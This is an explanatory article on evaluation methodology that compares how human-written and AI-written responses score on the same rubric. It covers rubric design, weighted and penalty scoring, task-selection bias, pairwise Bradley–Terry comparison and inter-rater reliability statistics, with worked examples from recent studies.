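# Scoring human and model responses on the same rubric

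## What does it mean to score people and models on one rubric?

A shared-rubric comparison is a study in which people and AI models do the same tasks and raters score both sets of work with the same rubric. A rubric is a set of written criteria with their points or levels. Each piece of work is called a response, whether a person or a model produced it. Raters can be people or language models, and a language model that scores responses is called a model grader (many papers use "LLM judge" or "autograder").

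Researchers use rubrics when a task has no answer key. A legal memo, or a decision about a chemical reaction that has gone wrong, can be good or bad in many ways, so someone has to write down beforehand what a good response contains. In *LabOPBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for laboratory work. They gave 100 open-ended questions on organic synthesis to five undergraduates, five PhD participants and eight AI models, and had every answer scored from 0 to 3. As a share of the maximum score, the undergraduates averaged 31.0% and the PhD participants 45.9%. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, reached 43.7%.

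### From essay marking to model testing

Both the rubric and the habit of checking a machine against human markers come from education. In December 1964 Ellis Page, at the University of Connecticut, began Project Essay Grade, an attempt to predict teachers' marks by computer. *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* reports that at least four teachers independently judged each of 272 school essays. The computer measured thirty surface features, including essay length, commas and average word length, and a regression weighted them to match the teachers' judgments as closely as possible. Page then compared the grades that four teachers and the program gave to 138 essays not used in the regression. In a table headed "Which One is the Computer?", the correlations between pairs of these five judges ranged from 0.44 to 0.61.

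Page returned to the project in the 1990s, and Education Week (1995) reported that the program could score typed essays more reliably than a handful of human judges. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), a university teacher marked 35 handwritten exam papers before seeing the AI system's marks, and used a printed copy of the same answer key the system received.

In all this work, students write the responses and the machine scores them. In shared-rubric comparisons, the machine also writes responses to be scored.

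### The procedure

Someone first chooses the tasks and decides what counts as doing them well. For LabOPBench, 22 contributors with laboratory experience wrote 756 questions from real materials such as photographs, spectra and instrument screens. The human comparison uses 100 of them. For each question, the contributors recorded the key evidence, acceptable alternative answers, critical errors, and what a response must do to earn 3, 2, 1 or 0 points. Two other experts reviewed each question, and a third settled substantive disagreements.

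Ideally, people and models work from the same materials under the same conditions, but reports often omit the human conditions. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks (standard tests) for models that read images. Of these, 49 give a human baseline, meaning the scores that human-written responses receive, and only one states a time limit for the people. Even a well-documented study can give one side an advantage. In *AI in the Hot Seat*, Cicek, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave twelve simulated emergencies from a cardiac catheterization laboratory to five early-career cardiologists and seven models available in mid-2024. Their prompt told the models to reason step by step. The cardiologists got no equivalent help, which Cicek and colleagues acknowledge may have favoured the models.

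The researchers then hide who wrote each answer, which is called blinding. Cicek and colleagues had a cardiologist remove disclaimers and conversational filler from the model answers, so that they read like the physicians' answers, without changing the clinical content. Thirty experienced cardiologists saw all twelve sets of answers side by side in random order and believed they were comparing twelve trainees. Few studies go that far, and the usual clean-up leaves clues about the source. In *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information*, the researchers removed names, logos and timestamps but acknowledged that wording and list structure could still identify a model. In *Mapping the Reliability-Readability Gap in the Education of Patients*, the researchers left web links in the answers, and some of those links may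 have contained tracking strings that identified the model. Both studies compared models only with one another. When a study also includes human answers, style can reveal whether a person or a model wrote each one.

Scoring starts with getting the raters to read the rubric in the same way. The graders in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), all with a master's degree or doctorate, first saw one strong and one weaker sample essay with their scores. Each then scored five essays, and every essay went to three or four graders. Graders had a better chance of a bonus if their scores were similar to those of other graders, which rewards agreement whether or not the agreed score is right. For LabOPBench, two of the eight models being tested, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also did the grading, without knowing whose response they were scoring.

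The last step is to calculate the scores, and some of the choices made here can affect the comparison. Li and colleagues add up a writer's points, divide by three times the number of questions, and average the results from the two graders. Cicek and colleagues, whose scale gives each writer a total out of 120, use a linear mixed-effects model, a regression that accounts for the same thirty raters having scored everyone, so that a rater's harshness is not mistaken for weak answers. The physicians averaged 80.7 and the top model, GPT-4o, averaged 87.4. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.00 to 13.37, so the data are compatible with anything from no difference to a large lead for GPT-4o.

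The comparison also depends on which human score is used. A model can score below the mean of five people and still outscore two of them, so "below the PhD average" is a weaker claim than "below every PhD".

### Three kinds of rubric

With a holistic rubric, the rater gives each response one overall level. In the study by Cicek and colleagues, cardiologists considered appropriateness, safety, adherence to guidelines and completeness together and gave each answer a single score from 0 to 10. LabOPBench's 0-to-3 scale is also mostly holistic, but each level is described separately for every question, so the rater has much less to decide.

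An analytic rubric scores each dimension of quality separately. Page used one in 1966, when 32 English teachers rated essays for ideas, organization, style, mechanics and creativity, traits he had adapted partly from the writing researcher Paul Diederich. The essay graders in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* scored five dimensions and then overall quality, so their rubric combines analytic scores with a holistic one.

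A checklist goes further and breaks the dimensions into yes-or-no criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls such rubrics atomic, meaning that the rater decides only whether a response does something, not how well. *PanCanBench* (2026), which tests models on questions about pancreatic cancer, has typical design rules. Each criterion is a complete sentence that a rater can judge by itself, and it earns full credit or none wherever possible. A criterion is worth up to 10 points, or down to minus 10 for misleading or undesirable content.

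Some education researchers would not call a bare checklist a "rubric", because it doesn't describe better and worse performance. AI researchers use the word for all three forms. Chen and colleagues date the shift towards explicit criteria to around 2023, when models had begun to produce open-ended work that a single overall rating described poorly.

Rubrics also differ in how general their criteria are. One list can serve for every essay, or each task can have its own. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade legal answers, distinguishes both approaches from grading against a reference answer, an expert's response that serves as the standard. A rater with only a reference answer has to work out which of its features matter, whereas with a task-specific rubric the examiner has already decided this.

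In pairwise comparison, the rater picks the better of two responses without using a rubric. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare this method with rubric scoring in *JudgmentBench*, a study of legal work by practising attorneys. They argue that rubric scores record where a response earned points, while a preference may reflect qualities that experts recognize but would struggle to list in advance.

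### The weighted score

Most checklists turn into a number in the same way. Give criterion $i$ a weight $w_i$, positive for something a response should do and negative for something it should not. Let $z_i$ be 1 if the response does it and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i z_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

or, in words, the points awarded, less the penalties, divided by the maximum positive points.

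Suppose a patient asks about a new medicine, and a pharmacist and a model both reply.

| Criterion | Points | Pharmacist | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct dose | +5 | yes | yes |
| Warns of a dangerous interaction | +3 | yes | yes |
| Explains what to do after a missed dose | +2 | no | yes |
| Cites a source that does not exist | −2 | no | yes |
| Score | | 8/10 | 8/10 |

The pharmacist earns 5 + 3 = 8 points, missing the 2 points for something the reply left out. The model earns all 10 points but loses 2 for making something up, so it also scores 8. The same total can therefore describe replies with different faults.

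The tie depends on how many points the rubric deducts for a fabricated source. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026), a test of AI agents that search the medical literature to answer clinical questions, deducts 6 points, more than a response earns for getting both the direction and the size of a treatment's effect right. With that deduction, the same model reply scores 4/10, while the pharmacist's stays at 8/10. Weights are judgments about importance, and experts can get them wrong. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to criteria that a simulated expert panel considered less essential.

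Real studies produce near-ties like this. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians rated reports on difficult medical questions without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The median overall rating was 4.0 for both human and model reports. But the human reports had a higher median for containing new information (4.0 versus 3.0), and also did significantly better on reliability and clarity.

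Small differences in the formula matter too. Gumus sets each response's score to zero if it is negative. The rule in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) allows negative scores for single responses and applies a floor only to the average over all responses. Both papers present their formula as that of HealthBench, a large 2025 test of health conversations. If a writer scores −0.4 on one response and 0.8 on another, the first rule gives an average of 0.4 and the second gives 0.2. A floor under every response therefore benefits writers who are usually good but occasionally very bad.

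Rubrics also differ in whether they give partial credit. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) does so on some dimensions, with 1 for a criterion met, 0.5 for one partly met, 0 for an omission and −0.5 for an error. One response met one of seven equally weighted criteria and partly met three, so it scored 35.71 out of 100. It would have scored 14.29 if "partly" had counted as "no".

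### Three things called "human scores"

"Human scores" has at least three meanings in this literature, and much confusion comes from switching between them. It can mean the scores that people's responses receive, which are the human baseline, or the scores that human raters give to responses from people or models. It can also refer to a human reference answer, which usually has no score because it defines full marks.

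LabOPBench contains all three. The PhD participants' score of 45.9% is a human baseline. Two experts also provided human ratings of a model's work by rescoring about a fifth of Claude Opus 4.7's responses to check the model graders. The average scores from experts and model graders differed by at most 1.39 percentage points in any category of question, though individual scores can differ even when averages are close. Every score was based on expert judgments written in advance. "Human performance" in this study is therefore 45.9% if it refers to the participants and 100% by definition if it refers to the people who wrote the answers.

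A claim that a model "matches human scores" could therefore mean that it answers as well as people do, that it marks as people do, or that its answers agree with an expert's. None of these implies the others. Page's program, for example, marked about as well as a teacher but could not write sentences.

Each kind of human score also has a weakness. A baseline depends on who took part and under what conditions. Ratings depend on the rater. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays. The reliability of a single professor's grades was 0.58, and that of the average of all 17 was 0.96, where 1 is perfect consistency. The three graders in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) each wrote their own checklist and often gave the same response different partial credit, so an automated grader had no single human score to match.

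Matching responses to a reference answer can rule out good ones that take another approach. *MedRealMM* (2026), a test built from online medical consultations, rejected direct matching for that reason. A model drafted each rubric with access to the original physician's reply, and the rubric was then revised until other physicians had no remaining objections. The original reply still influences the rubric, so a study that used that reply as its human baseline would give it an advantage.

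### What the scores are for

In evaluation, the scores are evidence of how good a model is, and the human baseline helps readers interpret them. A score of 43.7% means little until one knows that PhD participants got 45.9%. Rubric scores also help to build training data. Chen and colleagues describe developers using them to select example responses for a model to imitate, to sort responses by quality, and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever the model tries that scores well. Human ratings and reference answers matter more in training than baselines do. The third use is setting thresholds, such as a pass mark or a level of dangerous capability that calls for new safeguards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, therefore asks developers to state how many people produced a human baseline, what qualifications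 they had, how they were recruited and under what conditions they worked. Grading errors also matter most when scores are compared with a threshold. Nagl points out that a grader can correlate perfectly with human examiners and still put every grade three points too high, which leaves the ranking unchanged but changes who passes.

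## How should a rubric for both be designed?

A rubric for scoring both people and models has to separate good work from bad and give a person and a model the same chance of earning each point when their work is equally good. Most research on rubric design concerns the first requirement. A study can fail the second without anyone noticing, because a rubric that favors one side can look thorough and raters can still agree closely.

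### Specific or general criteria

The best-supported choice is to write criteria for each task. Nagl found that a task-specific rubric improved a model grader's agreement with human graders more than anything else did. A sample solution is a poor substitute. In a German study that Nagl cites, 15 or 16 examiners marked each of 15 mock-exam scripts using a sample solution but no scheme for awarding points. The highest and lowest marks for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale.

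Where a question has a correct value, the criterion should state it. *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun et al., 2026) presents a system that writes rubrics for financial research and compares it with five other automatic methods. One of them, Qworld, covered more of the experts' criteria than FinAutoRubric did when a match required only the same demand, not the same expected value. But on all three benchmarks, Qworld's rubrics agreed least with the experts' rubrics in ranking responses. For example, a criterion should read "gives the ratio as 4.2" rather than "gives the company's leverage ratio", which accepts any plausible number and so can reward whichever side, human or model, produces plausible numbers more fluently.

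The drawback is that someone has to write new criteria for every task. Lee and colleagues compromise with a bank of 200 task types, each with reusable criteria that models wrote and experts screened. The system then adds the details of the particular question. On one benchmark, removing the bank lowered agreement with the experts' ranking of responses from 0.616 to 0.581 on Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The bank helped most with projections and valuations, where the same analytical checks recur, and did not help with looking up a figure.

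### Yes/no items or a scale

Yes/no criteria make rating easier because the rater neither compares responses directly nor has to decide what a score of 7 means (*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). But they capture less detail, so a response that mentions a risk in passing can earn the same point as one that analyses it. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their own yes/no criteria may miss degrees of quality in subjective work such as creative writing.

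For studies that do use a scale, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested which range brings human and model scores closest together. Twelve graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so only the range changed. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 only if two sets of scores are identical. The correlation between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10.

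The 0–5 scale beat 0–100 only slightly, and not on every task. The 0–10 scale did best on open-ended chat answers from the MT-Bench benchmark, and 0–100 did best on judging how similar two sentences are. Agreement varied far more by task than by scale. On 0–5, it ranged from 0.517 for MT-Bench to 0.905 for sentence similarity. So 0–5 is no more than a sensible default. The experiment included no yes/no items and did not compare human writing with model writing.

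Scores on different scales cannot be converted reliably. When each model scored the same MT-Bench answers on all three scales, and the researchers mapped the scores to a common range, a model's agreement with itself averaged only 0.740. A study that scores human responses on one scale and model responses on another, then rescales, therefore introduces a difference caused by the scales themselves.

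### Weights and penalties

For *Xpertbench* (2026), a set of 1,346 professional tasks from ByteDance's Seed research team, experts labelled each criterion essential, important or optional and gave it 1 to 10 points, with no rule about how many criteria could be weighted highly. If too many are, the weights may have little effect on the total. *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) weighted clinical criteria from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical), and 108 of its 184 criteria got a 5. Claude Opus 4.7 met 83 of the 184, or 45%, and weighting lowered its score only to 43%, even though it met nine of the ten trivial criteria and only 45 of the 108 critical ones.

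Requiring a rubric's author to choose between criteria can keep them from marking every one as critical. In *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), a model compares criteria in pairs, deciding which matters more for the task. It makes each comparison twice, with the order swapped, and the method treats the two criteria as equally important if the answers disagree. These choices determine the weights.

Lee and colleagues instead require in advance that the criteria for what the question asks carry more than half the points. One of their questions asked for two leverage ratios of the retailer QVC. The draft rubric gave 25 points to each ratio and 25 to the denominator behind them. A reviewing agent raised each ratio to 30 points and cut the denominator to 15.

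Penalties need more care, because they tend to grow with the length of a response. Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal work at three intended levels of quality, and GPT-5.4 graded it on expert rubrics that deduct points each time a fault occurs. From the lowest level to the highest, the average positive points rose from 9.4 to 9.9 to 10.3, but the deductions also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0. The net scores were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, so the work meant to be best came last. Some of those deductions may have been deserved, but the better work was also longer, and a longer response has more room for faults. If models write more than people, deducting points for every instance of a fault puts the models at a disadvantage, while awarding points for coverage favors them. Capping the deduction for each type of fault limits the models' disadvantage.

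Nagl describes another useful rule from German examination law, under which an examiner may not penalize an error again in the steps that follow from it. A checklist built on one model solution easily breaks this rule. For example, a writer who picks the wrong start date for a legal deadline loses one point for the date, another for the deadline and a third for the advice based on it. A fairer criterion is whether the later steps are right given the writer's earlier decision. Nagl found no study that had tested whether automatic graders can apply such a criterion.

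### How a rubric comes to favour one side

Ismail and colleagues derived their criteria from a "golden answer" that a practising clinician drafted for each case. A second clinician checked the weights and looked for missing criteria, but the criteria still describe how one person would handle the case. They draw mostly on British and American guidance, which Ismail and colleagues acknowledge may not transfer to other health systems. If clinicians took this test, those with training similar to the rubric author's would have an advantage over equally competent colleagues from elsewhere, and possibly over the models too.

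In law, two opposite conclusions can both be defensible. German examiners are not allowed to mark a solution wrong if the candidate argues it consistently and with weighty reasons, though a weakly argued one can still earn fewer points. A rubric can follow the same principle by giving each accepted approach its own criteria and sending answers that take an unforeseen approach to an expert instead of scoring them zero.

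Criteria can also come from model outputs. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik et al., 2026) examines a benchmark for systems that search the scientific literature and write long reports with citations. To make a rubric, a model extracts points from several reports on the same question and merges them into one list. Whatever such systems habitually include can then become a requirement. A researcher would lose points for leaving out textbook background that any reader in the field already knows, and would gain nothing for an insight that appears in none of the reports.

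Many rubrics are written by both experts and models. For Xpertbench, Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted criteria from an expert's reference answer, experts rewrote them, and at least one other expert reviewed the result. The final rubric could still reflect both the expert's choices and the model's tendencies.

A third kind of bias comes from criteria that reward a method when the task was to produce a result. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a user wants Java code that converts any query in SQL, the standard database language, into one for MongoDB, a different kind of database, and wants it "to handle all the cases". Handling every case isn't realistic, so the human-written rubric requires a response to say so, define which queries it supports, and handle those. The model-written rubric treats "all the cases" as achievable and requires a particular software library and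 programming pattern, neither of which the user mentioned. Under that rubric, a response that falsely claimed to be complete passed and an honest one failed, as a good human programmer's response probably would have.

The draft QVC rubric had a milder version of the same fault. It required every input to come from a primary filing, though the question did not ask for that, so an analyst who took the right figures from a data service would have lost points. The reviewing agent removed the requirement.

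Writing the criteria before seeing any response prevents the most direct favouritism. For RubricBench, two annotators worked independently from the instruction alone, and a senior reviewer kept the criteria on which they agreed. In FinAutoRubric, the writing agent sees neither a reference answer nor a response, and the reviewer is a model from a different family. These precautions don't remove an author's assumptions about what a good answer looks like, however. For that, the useful check is a pilot. Researchers can score a few human and a few model responses, pick out the criteria that only one side tends to meet, and ask an expert whether each of them concerns quality or custom. Zhang and colleagues tried their rubrics on additional model responses before using them, and a shared rubric needs the same trial on human ones. (Developers who build training data sometimes want the opposite and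 tune a rubric until expert writing scores higher, which disqualifies it as a neutral measure.)

### Choosing tasks by how badly models do

A comparison can be biased even with a fair rubric if researchers choose the tasks based on one side's scores. Ismail and colleagues wanted a difficult test, so they kept a task only if their three models averaged below 0.60 on it. This rule does little harm when comparing those models with one another, and the study scored no human responses. But if someone later gave the same tasks to clinicians, the comparison would be biased against the models, because the tasks were selected for the models' low scores.

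Imagine six tasks on which the models and a person are equally good overall.

| Task | Models' average | Person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| E | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| F | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Average of all six | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Average of A, B and C | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The filter keeps A, B and C. The models now average 0.4 and the person still averages 0.6, so the person appears far better than the models, although their abilities haven't changed.

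In this example the tasks that are hard for models are no harder than usual for the person. In reality there is some overlap. Suppose the two sets of scores vary equally from task to task and have a correlation of $\rho$. If the filter lowers the models' average by $d$, it lowers the person's expected average by only about $\rho d$, which creates a false gap of

$$(1-\rho)\,d.$$

With $d = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the person leads by 0.1 only because of the filter. The gap disappears only if the same tasks are equally hard for both. Luck adds to the effect, because a model's low score on a task is partly bad luck with that one response, and the filter selects for bad luck. Any model not used in the filtering has the same advantage as the person.

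Benchmarks often keep only the tasks that models find difficult, because a test that every model passes is of little use. Xpertbench asked experts for tasks with low expected pass rates, then kept those that challenged the leading models. A study comparing people with models can instead choose tasks by their content, before anyone answers them. If it needs hard tasks, it can ask experts in advance which ones are hard, or screen on human and model pilot scores together. If only a filtered set is available, the human lead on it probably overstates the lead on ordinary work.

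### Who writes the better rubric?

RubricBench reports the largest advantage for human-written rubrics. It contains 1,147 pairs of responses to questions on coding, science, safety and other subjects, each with a human label for the better response. Zhang and colleagues asked model graders to pick the better response with no rubric, with one the grader had written itself, and with one written by humans.

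| Model grader | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Seven graders each scored 22 to 28 points higher, typically about 27, with human-written rubrics than with rubrics they wrote themselves. Generating more model-written rubrics did not help; GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four and 46.8% with 32. Adding human-written criteria raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 75.4% with two criteria to 85.3% with eight. Depending on the method, the model-written rubrics contained between 26% and 54% of the criteria that people considered essential. They most often lacked unstated requirements, such as refusing a dangerous request or asking for missing information.

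The size of the gap is partly due to how the pairs were selected. Zhang and colleagues favoured pairs in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident, which is why several graders without a rubric did worse than chance. People also wrote the human rubrics and labelled the better responses, so those rubrics had an advantage in predicting the labels. Neither point makes the model-written rubrics good, and the SQL rubric was wrong by any standard.

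The study by Hwang and colleagues seems to contradict this. Five experts each chose five research questions near their own field and ranked reports that answered them. For each question, they then ranked three rubrics by how well they covered the important content and how usable they were for the judgment just made. One rubric was pooled from several reports, one came from a model's own knowledge, and one was written by people for an earlier benchmark. Each type of rubric was in 50 pairwise comparisons. The pooled rubrics won 70% of theirs, the model-only rubrics 40% and the human-written ones 28%.

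These results need not conflict, because the two studies measured different things. RubricBench measured whether a rubric leads a grader to the right choice. In the deep-research study, experts said which rubric they preferred, mostly because of its coverage, and a list merged from several long reports covers more than one person's notes. The tasks also differed, since many RubricBench cases depend on one requirement that a careful person notices, whereas a literature review has dozens of relevant points and nobody remembers them all. Finally, the rubrics that won in the second study were a different kind from those that lost in the first. A RubricBench grader had only the instruction to work from, while the pooled rubrics drew on reports that were already based on literature searches.

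FinAutoRubric suggests that dividing rubric writing between humans and models may be more useful than choosing one or the other. Its experts write general guidance about evidence, calculation and points, and its agents then research and check the criteria for each question. Three experienced analysts compared the resulting rubrics with expert-written ones for 45 questions, without knowing which was which, and all three preferred the generated rubrics overall. They were in-house analysts, so the guidance may have matched what they were used to. When they preferred the expert's version, it was often because of its level of detail, but two disliked rubrics that scored intermediate steps, while the third wanted every step scored. On one benchmark, the expert rubrics also listed many unrequested facts.

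None of these studies tested whether a rubric is fair to both human and model writers, and a rubric could do best in all three comparisons and still be unfair. The pooled list that experts liked best is also the most likely to reflect model habits. A reasonable approach is for people to decide what the task requires and what would make a response unacceptable, then use pooled responses to find omissions. The pool should include human responses, and an expert should justify each addition by what the task requires, not by how often it appears in the pool.

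### When to compare in pairs instead

Pairwise comparison is sometimes the better choice. The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who argued in 1927 that people compare two things more reliably than they assign a value to one alone. Education researchers later used pairwise comparison to mark student work, as *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) recounts.

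To turn choices into scores, researchers usually fit a Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and sets the probability that a rater prefers $i$ to $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}.$$

Equal strengths give a probability of one half. If raters prefer $i$ to $j$ two times out of three, then $\theta_i$ exceeds $\theta_j$ by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The fitted strengths are those that make the observed choices most probable. Only differences between strengths affect the probabilities, so researchers must set the zero point by convention, for example by making the strengths sum to zero.

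JudgmentBench, a legal study by Yang and colleagues, is the most direct comparison of rubric scoring and pairwise preference. It uses 30 tasks from a private collection owned by the legal AI company Harvey, such as drafting a client email about a merger or answering a summary judgment brief. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote responses to each task, with instructions to make them "intermediate", "good" or "excellent" in six respects, including depth, precision and completeness. Then 51 lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, judged the responses. For each task, a lawyer saw one response from each level and either scored all three on Harvey's expert-written rubric or chose the better response in each of the three pairs. The lawyers alternated between methods from task to task and gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences in total.

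The question was which method recovers the intended order of quality.

| Measure | Pairs | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single comparisons that favour the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 min | 4.73 min |

The rank correlation makes the difference look larger than it is for any one judgment, because it pools all the lawyers who judged a task, about 17 for each pair of levels. If each of 17 independent lawyers is right 66.9% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time, so modest individual accuracy becomes a nearly perfect ranking. But if a rubric's average scores put the levels in the wrong order, adding raters only makes the wrong order more certain. The 12.7-point difference in single comparisons (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 18.6) is a better guide to what one rater gains by switching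 methods.

The rubrics did poorly partly because they seldom distinguished the responses. When Yang and colleagues compared responses from different levels criterion by criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Penalties explain little of the problem where lawyers did the scoring, since removing deductions only raised the share of tasks on which the rubrics put "excellent" above "intermediate" from 57% to 63%. In a sample of five rubrics, most criteria concerned the six qualities that the researchers had varied, but they leaned heavily towards completeness. Rubrics with more criteria for judgment or depth might have done better, so the result is stronger evidence against these rubrics than against rubrics in general.

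The intended order also reflects the instructions given to one model, which isn't the same as the quality of its responses. An attorney with more than 30 years' experience found the differences realistic, but GPT-5.4 preferred the higher of two neighbouring levels only about two-thirds of the time. All six qualities rose and fell together, whereas a real lawyer's memo may be thorough but unclear. The higher-level response was also almost always longer. When the researchers made the lower-level response longer instead, the "excellent" response's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The advantage of pairwise comparison over rubrics was smallest among the most senior lawyers. Those with at least 20 years' experience favoured the higher level 55.7% of the time when comparing pairs and 50.6% when using rubrics.

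JudgmentBench's most serious gap for comparing human and model responses is that it contains no human-written ones. Yang and colleagues left them out partly because sorting human work into quality levels would itself require a trusted measure of quality. Unlike a lawyer comparing two drafts by the same model, one choosing between a colleague's draft and a model's may recognize which is which, and no one can tell from the preference alone whether that decided the choice. A rubric does not prevent this either, but it leaves a record of each point that someone else can check against the text.

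The main reason to keep rubrics is that they record how each answer was judged. Nagl calls grading auditable when others can check the standard, its application to each answer and the final decision. An aggregated preference shows only the decision. Hwang and colleagues found that when experts with nearby expertise gave only an overall preference, it matched the model grader's coverage score in 25.0% of pairs, compared with 58.3% when they rated coverage itself. Overall preferences were useful for ranking whole systems, but much less so for judging a single report or identifying what was wrong with it.

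Rubrics also put scores on an absolute scale. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) distinguishes tasks that need a calibrated score for each response by itself, such as educational feedback or rewarding a model in training, from those that don't. Bradley–Terry strengths cannot provide such a score because they don't measure whether a response would pass, and the best of five dangerous treatment plans would still rank first.

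Either rubric scoring or pairwise comparison can take less work, depending on the number of responses. The lawyers took less than half as long to choose between two responses as to score one on the rubric, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of responses. For the ten people and eight models in LabOPBench, scoring takes 18 judgments per question, while comparing every pair takes 153. Researchers can compare only a sample of the pairs, but the results will be somewhat less precise.

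Pairwise comparison suits a study that asks whose work experts prefer, when there are few writers and the relevant qualities are hard to list. A study that has to identify what is missing, or whether any writer is good enough, needs a rubric. Using both methods on a subset of responses costs little compared with recruiting the experts. If the results disagree, that is a reason to check for qualities the rubric omits or irrelevant qualities that influenced the preferences. Yang and colleagues propose a hybrid in which raters use the rubric to choose between two responses instead of scoring them, but they have not yet tested it.

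## How much do raters agree, and how much agreement is enough?

Even with a careful rubric, two raters can give the same response different scores. If this happens often, part of the gap between human and model scores may depend on who scored the responses. Inter-rater reliability is the consistency of scores across raters. Researchers measure it with several statistics, and the same scores can have high reliability by one statistic and low reliability by another.

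### The main statistics

Percent agreement is the share of judgments on which two raters give the same score. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by chance. Two raters who each say yes at random 90% of the time will agree on 82% of judgments, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

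Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same proportions of yes and no but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement worse than chance. It suits yes/no criteria and other unordered categories. Correlations add little for such data. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) point out in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* that the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations are equal when every judgment is yes or no, so a paper that reports all three gives no more evidence than if it reported one.

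On a graded scale, ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as just as bad a disagreement as a 1 against a 5. Quadratic weighted kappa squares the distance between the two scores, so a gap of two levels counts four times as much as a gap of one. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average squared gap to the average squared gap expected by chance. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts judged model answers on three dimensions. The paper uses weighted kappa for the one graded dimension and ordinary kappa for the other two. It also reports the range across pairs of experts, from 0.74 to 0.90 on the graded dimension, which reveals an outlying pair that an average would hide.

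Krippendorff's alpha compares observed with expected disagreement in a similar way:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, with categories or numbers, and with missing scores, so it is useful when each rater has scored only some of the responses. For complete yes/no data, it is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to several raters. Rao and Callison-Burch calculate a difference of about 0.001 for 100 responses, three raters and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.6.

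The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the usual choice for numerical scores such as total points. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{responses}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{responses}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

The middle term in the denominator is the variation between raters' average scores. Some versions of the ICC leave it out and so measure only whether raters agree on how responses compare. Separate versions also exist for the reliability of one rater and of an average of several. "ICC = 0.8" is therefore ambiguous unless the version is given.

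### When almost every answer is a yes

Percent agreement and kappa can differ sharply when a criterion is very easy or very hard to meet.

| Both yes | Both no | Only rater A says yes | Only rater B says yes | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |

In the upper row, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. In the lower row it is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. Statisticians call this difference despite equal agreement the prevalence problem or the kappa paradox. The low value is still informative, because in the upper row each rater rejected ten responses and they agreed on only five. That should worry anyone who wants to know whether the raters can identify a failing response, whatever the overall agreement.

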